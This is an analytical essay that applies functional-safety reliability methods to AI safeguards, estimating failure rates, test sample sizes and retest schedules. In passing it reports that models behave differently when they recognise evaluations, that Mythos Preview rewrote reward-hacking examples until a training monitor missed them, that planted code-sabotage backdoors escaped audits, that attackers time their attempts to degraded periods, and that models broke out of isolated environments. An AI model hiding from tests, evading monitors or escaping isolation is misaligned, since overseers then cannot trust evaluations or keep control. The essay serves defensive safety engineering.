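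Suppose an intact safeguard misses 2% of serious requests and a degraded one misses 40%, which is close to what Llama-3.1-8B did after its longest training on code. If the safeguard is degraded for 6.25% of the time, or about 23 days a year, the result is:

0.02 × 0.9375 + 0.4 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.044

About one serious request in 23 gets through. Assuming that the safeguard stops nothing while degraded and everything the rest of the time would give 0.0625, which is too high. Relying on a test of the intact safeguard would give 0.02, which is less than half the correct figure. The table shows what each part of the formula contributes.

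| Change to the example | Probability of failure on a demand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.044 |
| Intact safeguard misses half as many (p₀ = 0.01) | 0.034 |
| Degraded for half as long (U = 3.1%) | 0.032 |
| Degraded safeguard misses half as many (p₁ = 0.2) | 0.031 |
| Never degraded | 0.020 |

With these numbers, halving the degraded time helps slightly more than halving p₀, the error rate of the intact safeguard. But no testing schedule can bring the total failure probability below p₀, just as no testing schedule can bring a valve's below P_TIF, the allowance for faults that no test reveals. If the safeguard is degraded for less than about 17 days a year, most failures happen while it is intact, and improving the classifier helps more than detecting the degradation sooner.

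Language models easily break two of Ladkin's conditions for using a constant p. Each trial has to begin from a proper starting state, but a chat model carries the earlier conversation into its next answer, so the tenth request in a conversation is not a fresh trial. Counting the conversation as a single demand avoids this problem. Ladkin also warns about masking, where a hardware failure hides a software error on the same demand. Similarly, a model may refuse a dangerous request that a classifier missed. The refusal prevents harm, but an estimate of the classifier's p₀ must still count the miss.

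### Software doesn't wear out

Unlike a valve, which corrodes gradually, an AI model's stored weights don't change by themselves. IEC 61508 assigns no failure rate λ to software and instead requires particular development methods.

The methods depend on systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for the confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for a given safety integrity level (SIL). *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the next Part 3 from the British standards body BSI, requires measures and techniques "graded against the required systematic capability" to avoid and control software faults, and sets requirements for anyone who later modifies the software. According to the IEC, the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its software has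 achieved.

This approach relies on long experience of which methods prevent errors in ordinary programs, and there is much less such experience with AI. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, notes that the techniques used to build AI are very different from those that safety standards recommend. It concludes that developers will have to close the gap with other safety arguments, and that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI.

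The most detailed account of the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An ordinary safety program starts from a written specification, and an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. In machine learning, training data largely replace the specification, so there is often no individual requirement to trace. Engineers also usually design the safety measures in an ordinary program not to interfere with each other, so they can check each one separately. In a trained model, data added to reduce one risk can disturb the measures against another. The loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning is a similar effect.

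#### Treating changes as random failures

If prescribed methods can't give enough assurance, a statistical estimate becomes more attractive. Ladkin's defence of statistics for ordinary software, that its inputs can arrive at random, also applies to changes. The data and settings may fully determine whether a fine-tuning run weakens a model's refusals, but nobody can yet predict the result, so for the company it is a matter of chance. If changes arrive at random at a rate c and each has a probability q of weakening the safeguard, harmful changes arrive at the rate:

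λ = cq

The company can then use the same method as for a valve to estimate how long the safeguard spends degraded. A related step is to extend the statistical assumptions for hardware to the environment an AI system works in. TR 5469 describes this step as relatively novel but relevant.

One reason to distrust this λ is that companies release updates in batches, so changes don't arrive evenly. If a company tests its safeguard on the first day of each quarter and installs its updates on the second, any damage lasts for nearly the whole interval instead of half of it. U in the example doubles to 12.5%, and the probability of failure on a demand rises to 0.068. If the company installed the same updates the day before each test, U would be close to zero. An average that assumes randomly timed changes would be wrong in both cases.

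The probability q is not stable either. In the fine-tuning experiments, the damage depended heavily on the training method, so a record of mild adjustments is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a complete retraining. Ladkin points out that changed software is a new item, since a change of design is not a repair in the usual sense. The old test record still counts when a technician replaces a worn valve with another of the same type, but it may not count when a company replaces a model's weights.

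The main objection is that a company can test its own model straight after a change, so it doesn't need to treat the date of the change as random. The objection doesn't apply to changes whose effect the company doesn't realise, such as an edit to a network setting, or to unannounced changes by a supplier. For these, λ = cq is a reasonable first approximation.

A safeguard can also get worse without anyone changing it. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs stop resembling the training data, from concept drift, in which the correct answer to the same input changes. The report's example of concept drift is a system that uses distance measurements to judge how close a worker may safely come to a machine. If the machine later runs faster, a distance that used to be safe no longer is, even though the sensor and the model haven't changed.

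Both data drift and concept drift can affect an AI safeguard. Data drift occurs when people disguise requests in a new way that a classifier never saw in training. A discovery that makes a formerly harmless chemistry question dangerous is an example of concept drift. In either case, p₀ rises with no entry in any change log. Drift is the closest equivalent to wear in an AI safeguard, so it is a reason to test periodically even when the model stays the same. The usual remedy is to retrain or update the model, but that change could also weaken it.

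### Attackers who look for gaps

High pressure in a vessel has nothing to do with whether the relief valve is stuck. Demands therefore occur while the valve is stuck only in proportion to the time it spends stuck, and U is the right weight for them. However, people who want dangerous answers from a model may look for periods when its safeguard isn't working. They can try every new version on the day it appears, or wait until someone else reports that a request now works.

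If a is the share of serious attempts made while the safeguard is degraded, it takes the place of U:

probability of failure on a demand = p₀(1 − a) + p₁a

| Share of attempts in degraded periods | Probability of failure on a demand |
|---|---|
| 6.25% (no targeting) | 0.044 |
| 12.5% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.115 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

When half of the attempts fall in the degraded periods, the failure probability is nearly five times as high as without targeting, although the safeguard itself is no worse. This increase takes it from the SIL 1 band to a value too high for any SIL. It requires attempts to be 15 times as frequent in degraded periods as at other times. Someone who sent a mild test request every morning and attacked only when it succeeded could easily reach that ratio.

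Moving the proof test to just before a dangerous season works for a plant because the new schedule doesn't affect the weather, but it might affect when attackers target an AI safeguard.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 0.02, 35 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success against an intact safeguard. Many chat systems choose their words partly at random, so repeating the same request can be enough. If a system always gives the same response to the same request, the first person to find a request that works can share it, and the failure probability for that request is 1 until someone fixes the fault.

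Extra safeguards help less against attackers than against accidents. TR 5469 describes adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a model give a very different output. In images, people generally can't see the changes. These inputs often also fool models with a different design from the one they were made for. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2% of dangerous requests. If their errors were independent, 0.04% of dangerous requests would get past both. But if one in ten of the requests that get past the first also gets past the second, the figure is 0.2%, five times as many. TR 5469 notes that combining different models doesn't always give enough protection, and that two well-known defences designed to clean up altered inputs have failed in some scenarios.

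Functional safety standards mostly leave protection against attackers to security standards. BSI's draft of the next Part 1 requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, but it doesn't cover the precautions against them. An engineer who follows the draft would know that an attack is possible but would have no term for it in PFDavg.

The unadjusted formula is still useful because many demands don't come from attackers. A user may innocently ask how to combine two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed. An AI agent may try to reach an outside address because someone gave it the wrong instructions. Such demands are roughly independent of the safeguard's condition. Outsiders also can't target a gap they have no way of detecting, such as a fault in a company's internal monitoring. A developer can make separate estimates for accidental and hostile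 demands, using U for the former and p₁ as a cautious figure for a single hostile attempt.

### Missed demands that nobody notices

After an accident at a plant, investigators usually find the broken safeguard. But when an AI safeguard fails on demand, there may be no visible result, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

Suppose a degraded model receives 100 serious requests a year and answers 40% of them. The first harmful answer comes after nine days on average. If somebody notices that answer and withdraws the model at once, the model gives only one. If the fault goes unnoticed for three months, it gives about ten, and after a year it has given 40.

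The number of harmful answers therefore doesn't level off the way accidents do when the first one reveals the fault. The yearly number is the demand rate multiplied by the failure probability. With 100 serious requests a year and a failure probability of 0.044, about four harmful answers get through each year.

A known harmful answer doesn't prove that an AI safeguard has degraded either. A valve that never fails when intact must be broken if it misses a demand, whereas an AI safeguard may have made one of its ordinary errors. In the example, failures in the degraded state account for 0.025 of the total failure probability of 0.044, so a single known failure raises the probability that the safeguard is degraded from 6.25% to 57%. That is good reason to run a proper test.

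A correct refusal is also weak evidence that the safeguard is working, because the degraded model still refuses 60% of serious requests. So a single refusal can't replace a proof test the way a successful shutdown at a plant sometimes can.

Repair is also less complete than in a plant. A new valve restores the original protection, but correcting a model doesn't take back the instructions it has already given, which someone may use months later. The number of missed demands therefore matters as well as the probability of missing the next one.

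AI companies can keep transcripts of what their models did and search them later for demands that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. This gives them an advantage over plant operators, who usually can't reconstruct a demand that their instruments never recorded. The search shortens the hidden period only if it happens soon enough, and it can't cover models that run on other people's computers.

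### Minor and grave demands

The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 of IEC 61508, on definitions, has separate entries for low, high and continuous demand. A single filter on a chat service can belong in more than one of these categories, because it handles insults and requests for pirated software all day but may receive a request for help with a biological weapon from a capable and determined person less than once a year.

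When a single figure covers all requests, good results on the common ones can hide complete failure on the rare ones. Suppose one harmful request in 10,000 is grave and the rest are minor. A filter that misses 0.1% of the minor requests and every grave one has an overall failure probability of 0.0011, compared with 0.0010 if it caught every grave one.

There is also reason to expect safeguards to perform worse on the rare requests. TR 5469 warns that repeated training on observed cases can overweight common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. People making seriously harmful requests may also put far more effort into disguising them.

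The hourly measure for frequent demands doesn't help. A filter that receives 1,000 harmful requests an hour and misses 2% of them fails 20 times an hour. SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the filter would have to miss fewer than one request in 100 million. But functional safety defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. Letting an insult through is not a dangerous failure in this sense, so counting such misses would be a poor measure of the risk that matters.

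The standard defines a safety function in relation to a specific hazardous event, so blocking insults and blocking help with weapons are two functions, even if the same filter performs both. Each needs its own demand rate and values of p₀ and p₁. The two may still degrade together, since one change to the weights can affect both.

Grave requests are rare. If a service receives one a year, ten years without a miss is weak evidence that its filter is reliable, because a filter that misses one in five would have an 11% chance of the same record. The estimate of the failure probability therefore has to come from tests with artificial requests, and it is reliable only to the extent that those requests resemble real ones.

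### AI in functional safety standards

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how far an assessor can apply existing methods.

| Class | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|
| I | Apply existing functional safety standards |
| II | Apply existing standards in part, and cover the rest with additional methods |
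| III | No known set of methods reduces the risk enough |

It combines these with usage levels, which describe how the AI affects safety. At the highest, A1, the AI is part of a safety system and can make decisions automatically. At A2 it has a supporting role, such as diagnosing faults in that system. Level B covers AI used only during development. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D the AI is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function. For levels A to C, the report's example classification allows only models that finish learning before they go into service.

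One product can contain parts in different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III. A classifier that blocks requests automatically and a model's own refusals would both resemble level A1 in this scheme. If either is in class III, the report gives no method for it.

Network isolation is the AI safeguard that comes nearest to qualifying for an ordinary SIL, because engineers can specify which connections a firewall must block and test each one. TR 5469 also covers safety functions without AI that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and a firewall around a test environment is close to that description. Good equipment would not have prevented the break-ins at outside companies, though, because they resulted from a misunderstanding, a systematic failure that hardware calculations do not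 cover.

TR 5469 is advisory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC are now turning it into requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. The project for Part 1 began on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body, says that Part 1 will set requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that protect against AI, and for AI used to develop safety functions. Part 1 is meant to be used alongside existing standards. A BSI notice adds that the document will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

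The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. BSI's draft of Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't list class III. BSI's draft of Part 3 lists all three classes without that condition, so the two drafts conflict. The final texts may resolve this before publication, which The 61508 Association expects in early 2027. If they keep the condition for class II and TS 22440 comes out after the standard, nobody will be able to fully apply the new rules to class II software until TS 22440 is published.

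No AI developer appears to have published a PFDavg or claimed a SIL for a model's refusals, a classifier or a sandbox. A calculated value such as 0.044 would be in the range for SIL 1, but the developer would also have to show enough systematic capability, and there is no accepted way to do that for class III technology. Buyers may still see a SIL quoted for the chips that run a model, because BSI's draft of Part 1 allows it for hardware that executes software of any class. That SIL concerns hardware faults, and a model that has lost its refusals can answer dangerous requests while the hardware works correctly.

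## Testing an AI safeguard

Even without a SIL, a developer can proof-test an AI safeguard. The test depends on the kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Test | The safeguard fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Send the model a fixed set of harmful requests | It answers more than an agreed share of them |
| Monitoring | Insert known-bad transcripts into live traffic | Too few of them reach a human reviewer |
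| Isolation | Try to connect to outside addresses from inside the environment | Any forbidden connection succeeds |
| Training rules, such as hiding the chain of thought from the scorer | Inspect what the reward code receives in a sample of episodes | Any sample contains something the code should not see |

The harmful requests stay the same in every test so that the developer can compare versions of a model. The test set should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass. If a classifier also protects the model, the developer should test the classifier separately, since the model's refusals can hide the classifier's misses.

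An isolation test should run from the machine and account that the model will use, and try every route to the internet. It should also try one permitted connection. If that connection fails, the test itself may be broken, so the blocked attempts don't show that the isolation works. Firewalls normally treat identical attempts the same way, so one attempt per route is usually enough.

Anthropic described automatic tests of this kind in April 2026. If two machines on its network must not exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't. But in January a model had already reached the internet from a supposedly isolated evaluation, so the tests evidently didn't cover at least one environment that needed them.

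### Sample sizes

Inspecting reward inputs is a sampling problem. If a fault affects a fraction f of training episodes, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes include at least one affected episode is:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples find the fault | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
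| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The first row corresponds to the error that exposed the chain of thought in Anthropic's training. Anyone who checked 100 random episodes, knowing that the reasoning should not be there, would almost certainly have found the error. The same check would probably have missed a fault as rare as the one in the last row.

Sampling by training environment can be much more efficient. Anthropic's error was limited to three types of task. If the reward code in each environment handles all its episodes the same way, one episode per environment is enough. A developer with 2,000 environments could then find a fault in any of them with 2,000 inspections, however few episodes it affected. A program could also do the check by changing only the reasoning in an episode and seeing whether the score changes.

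The same formula gives an upper limit on a model's failure probability. Suppose a model refuses all n harmful requests in a test. If its failure probability were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Showing that p is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. If the model fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 4,700 requests to show that p is below 0.001.

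A safeguard that meets the limit can still fail such a test. If its true failure probability is 0.0005, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a miss. At 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

These figures assume independent trials, but six rewordings of one request are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that using several rewordings of each question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, 3,000 requests would be equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, and the limit would be 0.003.

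A developer who wants to know whether a model has got worse needs a different calculation. Let p₀ be the failure probability before a change and p₁ the probability after it. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer has to send each version about this many independent requests:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Failure probability before | After | Requests per version |
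|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 15 |
| 1.5% | 7.6% | 180 |
| 2% | 5% | 590 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,000 |

The second row is the change that Zhang and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B after maths training. The last row is an example from Kaplan, who notes that published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%. Severe damage is easy to detect, but many published comparisons of small rates use too few samples to show anything about a single model. With a set of 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points.

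### Scores that shift with the procedure

A safety score also depends on details of the test unrelated to the model's safety. Fraser and colleagues ran the same 440 requests five times on the same models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the choice of words partly random. The scores varied enough between runs that chance could have changed a researcher's conclusion, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and responded with racist abuse in another.

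The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear effect. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend testing at every setting available to users. A test at zero temperature is easier to repeat, but it gives little evidence of how a product behaves at 0.7.

Scoring adds further error. In that study, the AI judge's agreement with human raters was 81% on a measure that corrects for chance. The judge also counted some harmless answers as failures. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, one model answered with a remark about the economy, and the judge recorded the request as fulfilled. The score therefore measures willingness to answer more than harm.

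The test can also break a provider's rules. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning, probably because some requests asked for political messages. The researchers had to leave out ten of their 440 requests for the rest of that experiment. Anyone who tests a model through a commercial service may need the provider's permission first.

Kaplan borrows two checks from laboratory measurement. The first is a null test, in which an unchanged model answers the same questions twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On a set of questions testing whether models declined unnecessary power or resources, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. The second check uses models with known damage. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical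 advice, varied the share of harmful advice from none to all, and checked whether the score changed accordingly.

Most of the noise came from the models. The AI classifier that labelled their answers gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored them again, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better classifier. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. But results for an unmodified model also differed by up to three points between servers, and more questions would not remove that difference. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore use the same server.

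Averaging scores across kinds of behaviour can also hide a fault, as combining minor and grave requests can. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two had clearly worsened.

### Reasoning that hides a fault

Many models can reason before they answer, and operators often shorten or switch off this reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, then tested it with and without reasoning. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers about power and resources, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. It also shows how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

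| Harmful share of training data | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, but the same weights performed 30 points worse with reasoning off. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would approve this model, and a customer who later switched reasoning off to cut costs would get the damaged behaviour.

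About 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, hid roughly four-fifths of the drop in the 75% model. Meaningless filler in place of the reasoning also seemed to hide some of it, though that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so as far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not planning misconduct and then concealing it.

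The experiment used one small reasoning model, and the hidden range may be narrower or wider in larger ones. But testing with reasoning both on and off only doubles the amount of testing and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### Seeded tests of monitoring

A monitoring system may fail to flag a bad transcript, or a later filter may discard the flag before a person sees it. A seeded test can detect both failures by hiding known-bad transcripts among ordinary ones and counting how many reach a reviewer.

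Anthropic reported such a test in April 2026. Its staff had produced five transcripts of misconduct in an exercise to challenge its defences, and the company inserted them into a day of internal traffic from its AI models. The second stage of its monitoring removes about 95% of the first stage's flags, but it forwarded four of the five transcripts.

Finding four of five inserted transcripts is compatible with a true detection rate from 28% to 99.5%. If Anthropic had inserted 100 transcripts and found 80, the range would have been 71% to 87%. The test also covered only one of two routes through the system. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on detection, so even a precise result would apply only to the filters in use during the test.

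Each stage reduces the overall detection rate. If the first stage flags 90% of bad transcripts and the second passes on 80% of those, reviewers see 72% of all bad transcripts. Testing each stage separately shows where the losses occur. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer through this route. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage was focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

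Larger tests of individual monitors gave mostly high detection rates, but the rates depended on how the testers made the bad examples. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Anthropic similarly tested its training monitor on examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor detected about 90% of the tested kinds often enough for staff to treat them as serious. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. When Mythos Preview had one attempt, the monitor still detected all of them often enough to meet that threshold. When it could read the monitor's reasoning and try repeatedly, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers repeated attempts unrealistically hostile because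 it does not train its models against this monitor. Even so, a detection rate measured on known examples is a poor guide to how well the monitor would perform against someone who can adapt to it.

### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

Before a release, Anthropic's staff and automated agents audit a model by questioning it and observing it in simulated situations. To check whether these audits work, the company trains or instructs models to misbehave and then audits them.

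| Models audited | Result |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 with a carefully hidden misaligned trait | Human investigators found the trait |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to show various odd behaviours | An automated audit found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with subtly harmful training | An automated audit rated all four worse than normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic | A person working with an automated agent identified all three |
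| A model that added flaws to code only in particular circumstances | The audit missed it |

Anthropic counts four exercises, but its notes describe five, including the latest. It also writes that every earlier exercise succeeded, overlooking three misses by the automated audit of Sonnet 3.5. One of the missed models was deliberately doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

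The model in the last exercise misbehaved only when its use met certain conditions over several sessions, and Anthropic had not trained it to deny or conceal what it did. The audit could have found the fault only under those conditions, which it did not create. Similarly, the surface tests at Macondo could not reveal a fault that mattered only when the rig lost power. However, Anthropic's monitoring detected the model's harmful behaviour, and its training monitor flagged the data used to produce it.

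An audit also needs normal models for comparison. In the Sonnet 4.5 exercise, the auditors correctly cleared two normal models. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, a brief manual review found worrying behaviour in all four harmful versions and, to a lesser degree, in the four normal ones. Without the normal versions, the review would have seemed better at distinguishing harmful models from normal ones than it was.

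Such exercises are the closest equivalent to measuring a valve test's coverage by planting faults. But their results apply only to faults like the planted ones, and only the Haiku exercise involved extensive work to make the fault hard to find.

### Training on the test

A fixed set of test requests loses its value if the model has learned the expected answers. This can happen when copies of the test get into the training data, or when a developer keeps adjusting training until the score improves. The model then performs well on those requests without becoming safer on similar ones.

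Developers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in a test file to help them find and exclude copies of it. Anthropic uses these strings to keep public test sets out of its training data. It also keeps its main monitors and audits out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, staff reproduce it in a separate, simpler test and use that test to develop a correction. The training examples for the correction come from a third source. A better result on the original audit is then better evidence that the correction has generalised.

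This separation cannot be complete, because the audit still influences which problems staff work on. It can also fail by accident, as it did when the chain of thought was exposed. Even so, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk that Mythos Preview had learned its alignment tests.

Training that merely resembles the test can cause a similar problem. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training in a chat format made the model look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent. A company that deploys an agent therefore can't rely on chat questions, however many it uses.

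### Evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of equipment that detected when it was being tested. Software in the cars used readings such as speed and steering-wheel position to identify the official laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in September 2015. No number of extra laboratory tests would have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment.

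A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which was a deliberate fraud. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose seemed to be practical use or assessment. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

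The result is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each company (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) did better than that company's other models. All three now have successors, which may do better.

These figures show how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. If the models answer honestly, the figures should be an upper limit on how often they notice a test unprompted. The scores also have a known bias, because which model wrote a transcript of real use explained 11% of the variation, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models. The real conversations came from public collections, so they may not resemble any one company's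 traffic.

Evaluators also count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 recognised an alignment test in 14% of samples. Forkast reports that Apollo later found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that the newer model's lower rate could be because it noticed tests less often or because it noticed them but mentioned them less often.

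Counts based on a model's chain of thought miss some evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of the test report for Mythos Preview, the model's activations suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5% of its turns, while it mentioned a test in 1.1%. Anthropic acknowledged that spoken awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

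*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

#### Effects on behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, so these rates alone don't show that test results are wrong. OpenAI states that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. To measure this influence, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying this may mean that the model is less safe in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting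 a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real attacker.

Other evidence suggests that recognising a test has a small effect on a model's behaviour. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, but the questions that looked most like tests did not hide more damage than the others. Kaplan also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic found only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour but considered the trend worth watching.

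If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result is biased, and a larger sample doesn't correct the bias. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, and it recognises 80% of test requests. The test will then estimate the failure probability at 3.6%. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the true figure is close to 10%, and more test requests only make the 3.6% estimate more precise. OpenAI accordingly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

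#### Remedies

One remedy is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Kaplan cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave during the test as it did with real users. Anthropic used a similar method on Mythos Preview and found modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, but little change in deception or power-seeking. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose hidden misbehaviour in its own models, and did not use it in its most realistic audits. Outside evaluators usually can't use the method because they lack access to the activations.

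Reading the activations without changing them can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. In Kaplan's experiment, an internal measure of power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, even when reasoning hid the damage in the answers. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, without making the model behave worse. The developer therefore needs to compare the reading with one taken after harmless training. OpenAI has called for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

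Developers can instead make tests more realistic. In some audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model working tools on isolated computers, copies of the company's own code and excerpts from real sessions. Anthropic has not measured how much this helped. Testers can also take a real conversation, remove the last few messages and let the model under test write its own. Li and colleagues found that transcripts from different model families still differed even after nine messages were replaced. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, and publishing how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

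Observing the model in real use is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. Anthropic relies mainly on this method for Mythos Preview, which its staff used for their own work under monitoring. The most worrying behaviour in early versions was found this way rather than in the prepared tests. Real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it includes few extreme or hostile situations, so a developer still needs artificial requests.

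## When to retest an AI safeguard

Changes introduce most faults in an AI safeguard, so a developer's retest schedule depends mainly on how many changes it makes and how soon it tests after each one.

### Dead time between scheduled tests

Suppose a company makes N changes a year to a model and the software around it, and each change has a probability q of degrading the safeguard. Harmful changes then arrive at a rate of Nq per year. If the company tests every τ years and the test finds every fault, a harmful change stays in place for τ/2 years on average. The share of time for which the safeguard is degraded is:

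dead time ≈ Nqτ/2

This is λτ/2 with Nq in place of λ. Dead time here includes periods when the safeguard still stops some demands but fewer than it should.

If a company makes 50 changes a year, each with a 1% chance of degrading the safeguard, and tests the safeguard quarterly, it will be degraded for about 50 × 0.01 × 0.25/2 = 6.25% of the time. (The exact average is 6.0%, because a second harmful change sometimes occurs while the first is still in place.) These inputs are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own.

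At these rates, a harmful change occurs about once every two years and remains in place for about six and a half weeks. Nearly nine in ten quarterly tests find nothing, so the company learns little about q from them. If 50 changes in a row do no harm, the company can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 harmless changes in a row, or six years, and by then the company would probably be using different models.

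### Testing after every change

The company could instead run a quick test within three days of every change. Suppose this test catches 90% of the faults and a yearly audit, meaning a much fuller test, finds the rest. If C is the coverage of the quick test, d its delay and A the time between audits, both in years, the dead time is:

dead time ≈ Nq[Cd + (1 − C)A/2]

For the example, this is 0.5 × (0.9 × 3/365 + 0.1 × 1/2), or about 2.9%, less than half the figure for quarterly tests. The quick test misses only one harmful change in ten, but those changes stay in place for six months on average and account for 87% of the dead time.

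| Plan | Dead time |
|---|---|
| Full test every quarter, none after changes | 6.3% |
| Quick test within three days, yearly audit | 2.9% |
| Quick test before release, yearly audit | 2.5% |
| Quick test within three days with 95% coverage, yearly audit | 1.6% |
| Quick test within three days, audit every six months | 1.6% |
| Quick test within three days, audit every quarter | 1.0% |

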